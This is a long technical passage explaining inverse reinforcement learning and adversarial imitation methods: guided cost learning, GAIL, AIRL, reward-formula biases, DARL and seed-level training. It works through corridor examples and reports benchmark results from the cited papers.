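A robot arm has continuous positions and speeds, so nobody can list its states, and its designer often doesn't know its exact dynamics. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimate the partition function from M sampled paths:

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(R(path)) / q(path),

where q(path) is the probability with which the sampler produces that path. Dividing by q corrects for the sampler's preferences. In the two-press corridor, a sampler that presses buttons at random has q = 0.25 for every play. After the gradient step above, the play that reaches the coin contributes 2.12/0.25 ≈ 8.5, each play that ends on square 3 contributes 4, and the play that ends in the pit contributes 3.1. Their average is 4.9, the correct Z.

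A small sample could easily miss the coin and give an estimate below 4. In a long task, random presses would almost never produce a good path, although good paths account for most of Z. The best sampler produces paths in proportion to exp(R), as the model does. Guided cost learning therefore trains a policy on the current reward to guide the sampling towards paths with high reward. It then updates the reward using all the samples so far and improves the policy again.

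When Finn and colleagues updated the reward on small batches, they also had to add demonstrations to the samples. Otherwise the algorithm could raise the reward of the demonstrated paths without limit, because the estimate of Z would not rise in response without samples near those paths. They also added two penalties for implausible rewards. One penalises abrupt changes in the reward's slope along a path. The other applies when the reward fails to rise steadily during a demonstration, since it should rise steadily if the task is to reach a goal.

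Training a policy while also changing its reward can be unstable. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, show that several newer methods with apparently different objectives all maximise the likelihood of the expert's actions, using the same gradient of expert average minus model average. These methods save time by improving the policy for only one round before each reward update, but too large an update can worsen the fit. Chen and colleagues limit how far the reward can move at each update, and prove that the likelihood then never falls, provided the policy is exactly optimal for the current reward. Their practical algorithm only approximates this. The guarantee also covers only how well the reward fits the demonstrations, not how it behaves in states outside them.

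### How the form of the reward affects new states

The likelihood gradient applies to any reward with adjustable parameters. The designer's choice of those parameters largely determines the reward's values in states without data.

The most flexible choice is a *table* with a separate number for each state. In the two-press corridor, the gradient for each square is the expert's average number of visits minus the model's. Starting from zero, one step gives the following rewards:

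| Square | 1 (pit) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (coin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Square 4 gets a positive reward just because it lies on the expert's path. If someone later extends the corridor to the right, the new squares have a reward of zero because none of the table's learned values apply to them.

A *linear reward*, which is a weighted sum of features, extends to new states. A weight on "coin" applies to a coin anywhere, and a penalty for left turns applies in any city. But a linear reward can underfit, because it can't express a goal that depends on combinations of features. A *neural network* can express such combinations, but it can fit the same demonstrations in many ways and may assign arbitrary rewards to states outside them.

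Finn and colleagues saw both problems on a real robot that had to pour almonds into a cup. A person gave 25 to 30 demonstrations by moving the robot's arm. With a reward that was a linear function of the robot's state, the robot never succeeded. With a neural network reward, the policy that the algorithm trained alongside the reward succeeded 84.7% of the time on new cup positions. But when they reused the finished reward to train policies for those positions, success fell to 34%. They concluded that rewards for complex motions tend to explain the demonstrations "only locally". On an easier task, placing a plate in a rack, policies trained with reused rewards succeeded every time.

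*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), the route study that Rawat and Rust describe, has the largest comparison of reward forms. The team split two weeks of trips by date and kept 10 million for evaluation. Before training a worldwide model, they compared several rewards in nine metropolitan areas by measuring how often the highest-reward route exactly matched the driver's route on the evaluation trips.

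| Reward | Parameters worldwide | Cars | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted travel time | none learned | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Travel time with hand-tuned penalties | none learned | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Linear in road features | 3,900 | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| One number per road link | 360 million | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Neural network plus one number per link | 360 million | 50.3% | 55.6% |

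The four learned rewards in the table use the team's algorithm, which assumes that drivers weigh all routes for a limited number of steps and then take the best route from there. The choice of algorithm mattered less than the form of the reward. With the combined reward, standard maximum entropy matched 50.1% of car trips, 0.2 points fewer than the team's algorithm. Worldwide, the combined reward raised the share of matched car trips from 42.8% to 49.6%. The reported gains of 16% for cars and 24% for two-wheelers are relative improvements over the hand-tuned penalties.

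A reward with one number per link is a table, and it did well because the evaluation trips used the same roads as the training trips. In Nottingham, for example, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. The table corrected this error by learning a large positive reward for that link, but the correction does not carry over to gates elsewhere. The table's top route was correct more often than the linear reward's, yet the table assigned much lower probabilities to the evaluation trips, so a better choice of route does not imply a better likelihood.

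The team considered training in one region and using the reward worldwide, but decided against it. The table can't provide rewards for links outside the region, and models were less accurate when tested on other regions. It's also unclear whose preferences the reward captures. The trips came from people using the app's navigation, and a driver who follows the app's suggestion partly demonstrates the app's previous reward. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route-choice research, notes that routes selected by a platform need not reveal what the population prefers.

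Adding parameters is one alternative to a linear reward, and *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rusu, Praturu and colleagues, 2026) offers another. The method learns an ideal point in the space of features and makes the reward fall with the squared distance from it. It measures this distance in a curved space, so the effect of one feature depends on the others. One of the paper's tests uses a 32 × 32 grid of coloured objects, where the features are the distances to the nearest object of each colour. The true reward is 1 near objects of two particular colours, −1 near only the first of these colours, and 0 elsewhere. Approaching the first colour is therefore good in some places and bad in others, which no linear reward can express. On four new grids with the objects in different positions, policies based on the curved-space rewards lost less true return than those based on linear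 or neural-network rewards.

Rusu and colleagues also fitted the paths of 18 museum visitors. Their reward had 15 parameters and predicted new visitors' paths better than a neural network with 1,601. This supports the idea that a well-chosen restriction on the reward's form can help more than extra flexibility when data are scarce, but the test set had only four visitors, all in the same room.

### Learning a reward that teaches the right actions

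Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*, argue that maximum entropy itself encourages overfitting, because it raises the reward on demonstrated states and lowers it on others that the model visits. Square 4 in the table above is a small example. They instead judge a reward by how closely a policy trained on it copies the expert's actions, which is the measure used in behavioural cloning (the "BC" in the name).

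The method has two nested steps, an arrangement known as *bi-level optimisation*. Let θ be the policy's parameters and ψ the reward's parameters.

1. The inner step runs the current policy in the environment, scores the states it visits with the current reward, and improves the policy by reinforcement learning: θ′ = θ + α × (gradient of the expected learned return).
2. The outer step compares the improved policy with the expert on demonstrated states, using the average squared difference between their actions, L = E[(π_θ′(s) − a)²].
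3. The reward's parameters affect L only through the policy update, so the chain rule gives dL/dψ = (dL/dθ′) × (dθ′/dψ). The algorithm changes ψ to reduce L, keeps the improved policy and repeats.

The outer step raises the reward in an explored state if a higher reward there would have moved the policy towards the expert's actions. States off the expert's path can therefore receive useful rewards, as long as the policy visits them. Cloning affects only the reward, and the policy still learns by trial and error. The reinforcement learning algorithm's update must be differentiable with respect to the reward, which rules out some popular methods.

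In the simplest test, a point on a plane has five steps to reach a goal at the centre. The learner gets four demonstrations, one from each corner. Szot and colleagues then froze each learned reward and trained new policies on it for 5 million steps, either from the original starting area or from one that did not overlap with it. The table gives the final distance to the goal, averaged over three runs. Adversarial IRL, one of the baselines, learns its reward by training a classifier.

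| Method | Policy trained with the reward | New policy, original starts | New policy, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial IRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Exact maximum entropy | none | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |

Guided cost learning's own policy reached the goal exactly, but training a new policy on its final reward failed, even from the original starts. The retraining test is meant to expose this failure. Exact maximum entropy computed the partition function on a fine grid, so sampling errors don't explain its result.

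Pictures of the rewards help explain the difference. BC-IRL's reward rose towards the goal from every direction. The adversarial reward was high along the four demonstrations, which formed an X, and almost uniformly low elsewhere, so a policy starting between the arms of the X had little to guide it. Policies trained on the adversarial reward for 15 million steps instead of 5 million did find the goal, ending at a distance of 0.08. So away from the demonstrations, the reward was more uninformative than wrong. The results at 5 million steps also varied widely between runs, with a standard error of 0.78 for the adversarial reward.

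BC-IRL's advantage here is similar to that of potential shaping, since a bowl-shaped reward mainly makes the same goal easier to find. Such a reward is to be expected, because BC-IRL adjusts the reward's parameters to improve the policy after a single update, which favours rewards that give immediate guidance.

The second test used a simulated robot arm with seven joints, which had to move its gripper to within 10 cm of a target. The 100 demonstrations had targets inside a cube with 20 cm sides. In the hardest version, the cube had 55 cm sides, and new policies trained for 1 million steps. Policies trained on BC-IRL's reward succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 34% for the adversarial reward. A cloned policy succeeded 35% of the time without further training, so the adversarial reward offered no advantage over copying. The gap between the two rewards was large only far from the demonstrations.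 With targets in a 40 cm cube, the success rates were 100% for BC-IRL's reward and 94% for the adversarial one.

More demonstrations from the small cube made little difference. With five demonstrations instead of 100, success in the hardest test was 69% for BC-IRL and 42% for adversarial IRL. The differences from the results with 100 were within the variation between runs.

BC-IRL also did less well on a harder version of the point task, which added an obstacle and had 50 steps per episode. From new starting positions, its policies ended 0.79 from the goal, compared with 0.83 for exact maximum entropy and 1.42 for adversarial IRL. The policy trained alongside BC-IRL's reward finished 0.08 from the goal, but new policies trained with that reward finished 0.62 away, even from the original starting positions. A hand-written reward for getting closer to the goal produced better policies than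 the learned one.

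## Training a classifier to tell expert from agent

Szot and colleagues compared BC-IRL with an adversarial reward, which comes from training a discriminator to tell expert from agent. This approach scales to complex tasks and needs few demonstrations. But a discriminator that trains a good agent doesn't necessarily provide a reward that a new agent can use.

### The training loop

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proposed the best-known version, usually shortened to GAIL. It adapts the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network produces fake images while another learns to tell them from real ones. In GAIL, a policy takes the place of the image generator. Training repeats four steps:

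1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its states and actions.
2. Train the discriminator D(s, a) to output the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. Its loss is the cross-entropy, which is −log D for each of the expert's pairs and −log(1 − D) for each of the agent's.
3. Give the agent a reward of −log(1 − D) for each pair it recorded, which is high where the pair looks like the expert's.
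4. Improve the policy slightly by reinforcement learning on this reward, then return to step 1.

(Ho and Ermon define D as the probability that the pair came from the agent, which swaps D and 1 − D in these formulas.)

The best possible discriminator is

D(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) / [ρ_E(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a)],

where ρ_E and ρ_π are the *occupancies* of the expert and the agent, meaning how often each of them takes action a in state s, with later steps discounted. Suppose that "press right on square 4" makes up 50 of 100 recorded steps for the corridor's expert but only 10 of 100 for the agent. Then D = 50/60 ≈ 0.83 and the reward for this press is about 1.8. Once the agent makes the press as often as the expert does, D falls to 0.5 and the reward to 0.69. The coin is worth as much as before, but the reward for walking towards it has changed.

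Ho and Ermon derived the method from IRL. They proved that a policy trained on an unrestricted reward, learned by maximum causal entropy, exactly matches the expert's occupancies. With few demonstrations, however, an exact match would exclude every state and action missing from the recordings. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of features gives a version of Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, which can't imitate an expert whose goal the features don't capture. GAIL instead minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agent's and expert's occupancies, which is zero only when the two are identical, and uses a neural network to smooth over gaps in the data.

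"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On a 3D humanoid, it matched the expert with every dataset size tested, while behavioural cloning never got above 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on one arm-reaching task. GAIL needed about as much practice in the environment as an agent trained on the true reward. All these scores are for the policy GAIL trained alongside its classifier, so they don't show how well a new policy would do if trained on the learned reward.

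### Why GAIL's final discriminator is not a reward

If GAIL succeeds completely, the agent's occupancies equal the expert's, and the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state-action pair they visit. Fu and colleagues conclude that this discriminator is unsuitable as a reward. A new agent trained with it would receive −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69 for each step, whichever action it took. For pairs that neither the expert nor the original agent visits, the formula for the best discriminator becomes 0/0, so the training objective does not determine its output there.

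This does not make GAIL worse at imitation, because its reward is only used to train the current agent to behave more like the expert. Once the two behave alike, the reward is no longer needed, and the policy contains what GAIL has learned about the expert.

### Building the agent's probabilities into the discriminator

Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, found a way to keep a reward. An ordinary discriminator has to learn about both the expert and the agent. But the designer can compute how likely the agent's own policy is to produce a given path, so the discriminator needn't learn that part. They write it as

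D(path) = p(path) / [p(path) + q(path)], with p(path) = exp(R(path)) / Z,

where q(path) is the agent's known probability and only the reward R and the number Z are adjustable. This discriminator is at its best when p equals the expert's distribution over paths, whatever q is. The ideal R therefore doesn't depend on the agent, and it survives after the agent has caught up with the expert.

They also proved that this procedure is equivalent to guided cost learning, the sampling method for maximum entropy IRL. The best Z is the same estimate of the partition function, and the policy again maximises R plus a bonus for randomness. The gradient for R is also the same, so training this discriminator maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations.

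The paper had no experiments. Fu and colleagues were the first to test its method, which they called GAN-GCL, using 50 demonstrations per task. On a simulated four-legged "ant", GAN-GCL scored 461, compared with 1,359 for GAIL and 1,538 for the expert. On a swimming task, it barely beat random actions. They found that a discriminator that classifies whole paths overfits easily. Each path counts as a single example, so 50 demonstrations provide only 50 examples of expert behaviour.

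Their own method, *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL), applies the same idea to single steps:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / [exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)].

Here π(a | s) is the current policy's probability of the action, and f is a neural network. The agent's reward is log D − log(1 − D). Both logarithms contain the same denominator, which cancels:

log D − log(1 − D) = log [exp f(s, a) / π(a | s)] = f(s, a) − log π(a | s).

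The average of −log π(a | s) over the policy's actions is the policy's entropy, so the agent maximises f plus the same bonus for randomness as the noisy expert.

At the optimum, the agent's policy equals the expert's policy π_E and D is 0.5 everywhere, as in GAIL. This requires exp f(s, a) = π_E(a | s), so f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s). For a noisy expert with a temperature of 1, f is therefore the advantage. If the expert presses right 88% of the time, f is about −0.13 for right and −2.12 for left. The training reward f − log π is 0 for both buttons at this point, so f is the function worth saving.

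AIRL scored 1,239 on the ant task, and Fu and colleagues consider the difference between AIRL and GAIL on such benchmarks negligible. However, Rawat and Rust describe the reward log π_E as equivalent to a cloned policy, so when AIRL's reward takes this form, it transfers no better than a copy of the expert would.

### Separating the reward from the shaping

To get something more portable, Fu and colleagues split f into two networks:

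f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The last two terms have the form of potential shaping, with h as the potential. The discriminator uses the whole sum during training. Afterwards, the designer keeps only g as the learned reward.

The split works because an advantage depends on where an action leads, while g does not depend on the action. In the example with states A, G and D, f has to be about 0 for pressing right in A and −9 for pressing left. Since g(A) is the same for both buttons, the difference has to come from h. Setting g to the true reward and h to the state values 9, 10 and 0 gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 for right and 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9 for left. Discarding h removes the penalty of 9 for pressing left, which sent the new agent to the wrong state after the buttons changed places.

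Fu and colleagues proved that, at the optimum, g equals the true reward and h equals the expert's value function, each up to a constant. The proof requires deterministic dynamics and a true reward that depends only on the state. It also requires that a chain of states connect every pair of states, where the agent can reach any two neighbours in the chain in one step from the same state. A board on which every move goes between a black and a white square fails this condition. Adding an option to stay put on each square would satisfy it.

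If g also depends on the action, it can absorb the whole advantage while h stays at zero, so the split provides no guarantee. But a state-only g can underfit. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one in the same environment as the demonstrations. The state-only version did better in tests with changed dynamics.

### Turning a probability into a reward

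GAIL and AIRL convert D into a reward with different formulas. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) compares four existing formulas and adds a fifth, DAIL, found by automated search. All five depend only on the log-odds x = log D − log(1 − D). For the best discriminator, x is log(ρ_E/ρ_π), so it is positive where the expert goes more often than the agent.

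| Method | Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| GAIL-heuristic | log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| AIRL | x | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |
| FAIRL | −x · exp(x) | 0.24 | 0 | −19.8 |
| DAIL | ½ D · (tanh x + 1) | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.89 |

FAIRL comes from minimising another standard measure of the difference between distributions. Its reward can look as if it has the wrong sign, because it is highest where the agent goes somewhat more often than the expert. Where the agent goes much less often, the penalties are steep and unbounded. Chirra and colleagues suspect that these penalties destabilise training, and FAIRL did poorly in their tests.

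The sign of the reward matters most in tasks where the agent can affect how long an episode lasts. Most implementations give no reward after the end, so ending is worth 0. Suppose the corridor's player starts on square 2. The discriminator outputs 0.5 for each press of right, 0.2 for stepping left into the pit and 0.1 for pressing left on square 3. It has correctly learned that the last two are unlike the expert. With γ = 0.9, the discounted rewards are:

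| Play from square 2 | log D | −log(1 − D) | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left into the pit | −1.61 | 0.22 | −1.39 |
| Right three times, to the coin | −1.88 | 1.88 | 0 |
| Back and forth between squares 2 and 3 forever | −14.6 | 4.15 | −10.4 |

With the all-negative formula, the best of these plays is to jump into the pit, because the penalty for one bad step is smaller than the total penalty for three ordinary ones. With the all-positive formula, the best play is to pace back and forth forever, because even a press that looks nothing like the expert's gets a small reward and keeps the game going. Going to the coin is the best play only with the AIRL formula.

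Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* how much this bias can affect benchmark results. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a longer episode earns more true reward. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every pair, so that GAIL's formula gave a reward of 0.69 at every step. The agent, trained without any demonstrations, still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than a cloned policy. A good score on such a task can therefore come from the reward formula rather than from anything the discriminator has learned.

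The same formula failed completely on tasks where a robot arm had to finish quickly, even with 600 human demonstrations. The diagnostic test suite *DERAIL* (2020) includes a pair of tasks designed to detect bias towards long or short episodes. Every step is worth +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so an algorithm with either bias does well on one and badly on the other.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that rewards which can take either sign, as in AIRL, overcome both biases. Kostrikov and colleagues disagree, because the discriminator easily recognises the agent early in training, which makes nearly all of the agent's rewards negative. If D were 0.2 at every step, AIRL's formula would give the player −3.8 for walking to the coin and −1.4 for the pit, so the pit would score higher.

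Their remedy is to treat the end of an episode as a state that lasts forever and to let the discriminator learn a reward for it. The expert reaches this state but an agent that paces forever does not, so the discriminator associates the state with the expert, which raises the reward for ending. An agent that ends its episodes too early spends more time in the state than the expert does, which lowers that reward. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned the tasks it had previously failed.

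### Searching for a better formula

Chirra and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to look for a better formula. They started with the four existing formulas, written as code. In each round, they gave the model pairs of formulas with their scores and asked it to combine them into new ones. They trained a policy with each new formula, measured the distance between the policy's behaviour and the expert's, and kept the best formulas for the next round. The search tested 200 candidates in three hours on a simplified version of the Atari game Space Invaders.

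The winning formula, DAIL, reduced the distance to the expert's behaviour by 20% compared with GAIL, the best existing formula, and raised the game score by 12.5%. It also worked on tasks not used in the search. On two other simplified Atari games, it clearly beat all four existing formulas. On five simulated robots, it had the highest average score, though AIRL had a slightly higher median. A second search on Space Invaders produced formulas of a similar shape.

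Chirra and colleagues attribute the improvement to how DAIL rewards bad behaviour. During training, most of the agent's state-action pairs had log-odds between −1 and 0, with a tail reaching about −2 that they associate with nearly random play. At −2, GAIL's reward is 18% of its value at 0, while DAIL's is less than 1%. Two simpler S-shaped reward formulas that give higher rewards in this range performed worse.

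Whether DAIL does better than GAIL depends on the penalty or constraint that designers usually add to stop the discriminator from overfitting. DAIL did better in three of the five settings tested. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the expert, DAIL averaged 0.85 across the three games and GAIL 0.73 with the penalty used in the search. Without any penalty, DAIL averaged 0.80 and GAIL 0.85.

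DAIL's rewards are also never negative, so, like GAIL's, they favour long episodes. In the corridor example, DAIL's formula gives 0.68 for walking to the coin and 1.32 for pacing forever. The robot tasks could not reveal this bias because all their episodes had a fixed length. Episodes in the games varied in length, and Chirra and colleagues suspect that AIRL did badly there because its mostly negative rewards encouraged the agent to end episodes early. The sign of the rewards can't explain why DAIL did better than GAIL, whose rewards are positive too. The search selected formulas by the policies they trained, so its results give no reason to expect that DAIL's final discriminator would be a better reward for a new agent.

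### A discriminator based on flow matching

*FM-IRL* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a flow-matching model as the discriminator instead of an ordinary classifier. Flow-matching models, which are also used to generate images and video, learn to turn random noise into realistic data. During training, the model takes points partway between noise and a real example and predicts the direction in which each point should move. Its predictions tend to be more accurate for examples that resemble its training data.

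Wan and colleagues train one such model on both the expert's and the agent's state-action pairs, with a label for the source. To score a new pair, they measure the model's prediction error under each label. The discriminator is

D = exp(−E_expert) / [exp(−E_expert) + exp(−E_agent)],

where E_expert and E_agent are the two errors. With AIRL's formula, the reward simplifies to E_agent − E_expert. It is high when the pair fits the expert's data better than the agent's.

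This method had the best final performance on five of six simulated tasks. In one of them, a robot hand rotated a block, and Wan and colleagues varied the starting and goal positions more widely than in the demonstrations. With 1.5 times the original variation, their method still succeeded more than 95% of the time. GAIL's success rate fell from about 91% to nearly 50% with slightly more variation than in the demonstrations.

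Wan and colleagues warn that such an expressive discriminator can easily overfit the expert's data and give misleading rewards in unseen states. They therefore also penalise the policy when its actions differ from expert-like ones that the flow model generates. The test on the robot hand measures the combined effect of the reward and this penalty, so the results don't show that the reward itself generalises well.

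### Freezing a reward that kept changing

In practice, GAIL's training stops before the discriminator is flat, so its final output still varies between states. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, explain why this output may mislead a new agent. At each stage, the discriminator only has to separate the expert from the current agent. By the end, the agent is skilled, and the discriminator may no longer be able to tell a beginner from the expert. This can happen because a neural network uses the same parameters for all states, so later training can change its output even in states that the agent no longer visits. A table would keep its old entries for those states.

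An experiment on HalfCheetah compared versions of GAIL's discriminator saved every five rounds. A separate agent was trained on the true reward, and its behaviour was saved at each stage, from clumsy to skilled. The early discriminators were better at recognising the clumsy behaviour. The final one failed to recognise it and gave it a higher reward than the skilled behaviour. A new agent starts out clumsy, so the final reward would discourage it from improving.

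Their remedy, DARL, averages the rewards from all the saved discriminators, so that some of them can recognise each level of skill. DARL also hides information about the dynamics from the discriminator. To evaluate it, they froze each learned reward and trained new agents under varied gravity. They then counted how often the learned and true rewards agreed on whether an update had improved the policy:

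| Task | GAIL | GAIL trained on all past play | State-only AIRL | DARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 26% | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| HalfCheetah | 63% | 33% | 29% | 92% |
| Hopper | 70% | 75% | 56% | 93% |
| Walker2d | 60% | 74% | 61% | 94% |

Training the discriminator on all the agent's past behaviour, not just the latest, helped on three of the four tasks. Policies trained on DARL's reward did about as well as those trained on the true reward. The table combines the effects of forgetting and changed gravity, but another experiment on HalfCheetah helps separate them. Without the part of DARL that hides the dynamics, the averaged reward could still train a new agent under normal gravity, but not under changed gravity. Averaging therefore seems to help with forgetting but not with a reward that depends on the dynamics.

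In theory, AIRL should be less prone to this problem because its ideal f doesn't depend on the agent. Its frozen reward did work from the original starting states in Szot and colleagues' simplest test. But the theory assumes an ideal discriminator, and AIRL's network, like GAIL's, learns from the current agent's behaviour.

A changing reward also makes training harder, because reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the value of each state from past rewards, and those estimates become outdated whenever the discriminator changes. *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (2018) partly addresses this by rescaling the rewards after each update to keep their mean and spread constant. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the same kind of forgetting in language models that learn from a discriminator, and mixes older responses into the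 discriminator's training data.

Other methods avoid a moving reward. *f-IRL* (2020) matches how often the expert visits each state, and the reward it learns stays valid after training. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) learns a score for how closely a movement resembles the demonstrations before any agent trains, then keeps it fixed. *FMP* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, notes that designers have to retrain an adversarial reward for every new policy, but can freeze a diffusion model trained on recorded movements and reuse it across tasks. Such a reward only measures whether the robot moves like the recordings, so the designer still has to supply a separate reward for the task.

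## What the classifier learns instead of the goal

A discriminator can lower its loss by using any difference between the expert's data and the agent's. The expert may perform better, but the data may also differ in the layout of game levels or the colour of a robot's gripper. If the discriminator relies on a difference that the agent can't influence, the reward no longer depends on how well the agent performs.

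Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov (2020), in *Demonstration-Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, illustrate this with a game whose levels contain 1 to 10 objects and 1 to 6 enemies, which makes 60 combinations. Suppose the expert plays three levels, with 3 objects and 4 enemies, 5 objects and 1 enemy, and 7 objects and 2 enemies, while the agent plays random ones. The discriminator can then tell expert from agent by counting objects and enemies, regardless of how either plays. If it labels the expert's three combinations "expert" and the other 57 "agent", it correctly classifies all of the expert's plays and 95% of the agent's.

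Each of the three combinations makes up a third of the expert's data and a sixtieth of the agent's. A discriminator that uses only the counts therefore has log-odds of log[(1/3) / (1/60)] = log 20 ≈ 3 on these combinations, and its log-odds on the others fall as low as the network allows. With AIRL's formula, an agent on a level with 5 objects and 1 enemy gets a reward of about 3 per step whether it plays like the expert or walks into a wall.

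### Memorised game levels

Many games generate a new level for each play, so an agent almost never sees the levels the expert played. Sestini and colleagues studied how this affects AIRL. They trained an expert on the true reward, recorded its plays and learned a state-only reward from them. They then ran the retraining test on random levels.

The first game, MiniGrid, has two or three rooms connected by doors on a 15 × 15 grid. The agent earns 1 point for each step it spends on the goal tile, and an episode lasts at most 30 steps. With 40 demonstrations and an agent trained on random levels, the discriminator's loss quickly fell to zero because the discriminator could recognise the expert's levels. The resulting reward was too poor to train a good agent. The method also failed with 100 demonstrations, and needed 1,000 to come close to the expert.

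Their remedy, DE-AIRL, trains the agent on the same levels that the expert played, called seed levels. In the counting example, each of the three combinations would then make up a third of both data sets, so the counts would give log-odds of 0 and the discriminator would have to use how the levels were played. In MiniGrid, with one demonstration on each of 40 seed levels, new agents trained on the learned reward reached near-expert scores on random levels.

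With 30 seed levels, the policy did well on those levels, but the learned reward did not work on others. When the expert and the policy share the same levels, the discriminator can't recognise the expert by the level alone, but it can presumably still memorise what the expert did in each one.

The second game, DeepCrawl, is a dungeon game played on a 10 × 10 grid for up to 20 steps. In the potions task, the agent earns 1 point for each red potion and loses half a point for any other item. In the maze task, it earns 10 points for each step near the goal, and in the ranged-attack task, it earns 1 point for each shot at a stationary enemy. Twenty seed levels were enough for potions and the maze, and ten were enough for ranged attacks. Without seed levels, AIRL failed on all three tasks with 100 demonstrations. With 1,000, it matched the results with seed levels on potions and the maze, but not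 on ranged attacks.

The table compares new agents trained on the DE-AIRL reward with policies that GAIL trained on seed levels. The scores are true rewards per play on random levels.

| Task | Seed levels for DE-AIRL | New agent with DE-AIRL reward | GAIL policy, same number of levels | GAIL policy, 100 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 40 | 12.19 | 9.00 | 9.21 |
| Potions | 20 | 3.78 | 1.71 | 2.38 |
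| Maze | 20 | 141.87 | 33.77 | 66.00 |
| Ranged attack | 20 | 2.30 | 1.01 | 1.11 |

The comparison favours DE-AIRL, because its agents were trained on random levels while the GAIL policies were trained only on seed levels. It shows that having a reward to retrain on helps, but not that AIRL's discriminator is less prone to memorising levels than GAIL's.

Sestini and colleagues also removed the shaping network from AIRL, and performance fell on every task. They conclude that separating the reward from the shaping lets the reward generalise across levels. But performance fell on the seed levels too, where the reward didn't have to generalise. Underfitting could explain this, since a state-only reward can't represent the expert's advantage without the shaping terms.

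Using seed levels requires control over the level generator. A designer has that control in a game but rarely has an equivalent on a real road. The designer also can't tell in advance how many levels are enough.

### The first attempts on Atari

In 2018, reinforcement learning outperformed humans on about 70% of Atari games when it had access to the score, but no IRL method had reached human level on any of them. Tucker, Gleave and Russell tried to improve on this in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* by adapting AIRL to images and giving it eight recorded plays by a trained expert. An Atari state contains 28,224 numbers, compared with 376 for a simulated humanoid, so the discriminator had far more details to memorise.

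Their basic version never did better than random play on Atari. In the racing game Enduro it scored zero, while the expert scored over 400. They suspected that the discriminator was overfitting because each update compared the expert with only the agent's latest 1,024 steps. So they added steps from several earlier rounds, and rescaled the rewards after each update.

They also used frames from random play to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each frame into a short code. The discriminator then received this code instead of the image. Standard autoencoders often lost small objects such as the ball in Pong, so they designed one that assigns each pixel to one of a few colour classes.

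On Catcher, a simple game of catching falling blocks, the improved versions performed almost as well as the expert. Most of the gain came from the extra agent data, and the autoencoder made no difference. On Enduro, the agents learned to accelerate and stay on the road but not to avoid other cars. They scored some points, but far fewer than the expert.

Tucker and colleagues checked for overfitting by showing the discriminator new plays by the same expert and counting how often it classified them as the agent's. An error rate above half would indicate that it had memorised the original recordings. Extra agent data sharply reduced these errors in both games. On Enduro, the autoencoder reduced them even more, and with 1,024 frames it did better than raw images with about 16,000. But extra data improved the agent's play more than the autoencoder did, so less memorisation did not translate directly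 into better play. All the scores are for policies trained alongside the reward, not for new agents.

### Irrelevant cues in images and movements

The same problem can occur when the environment barely changes. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) used 100 human demonstrations to train a simulated robot arm to lift a red cube, with camera images as input. GAIL did this reasonably well, but failed when they added a blue and a green block that were irrelevant to the task, because the discriminator memorised the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations.

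A discriminator that starts with the right cue may switch to a wrong one as the agent improves. Suppose the task is to lift a cube. Early in training, the agent is clumsy, so a lifted cube reliably identifies the expert. Later, lifted cubes appear in both the expert's and the agent's data, and the remaining differences are increasingly irrelevant to the task. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, a 2023 paper on these spurious correlations, warns that the policy may then settle in states that do not correspond to any meaningful behaviour.

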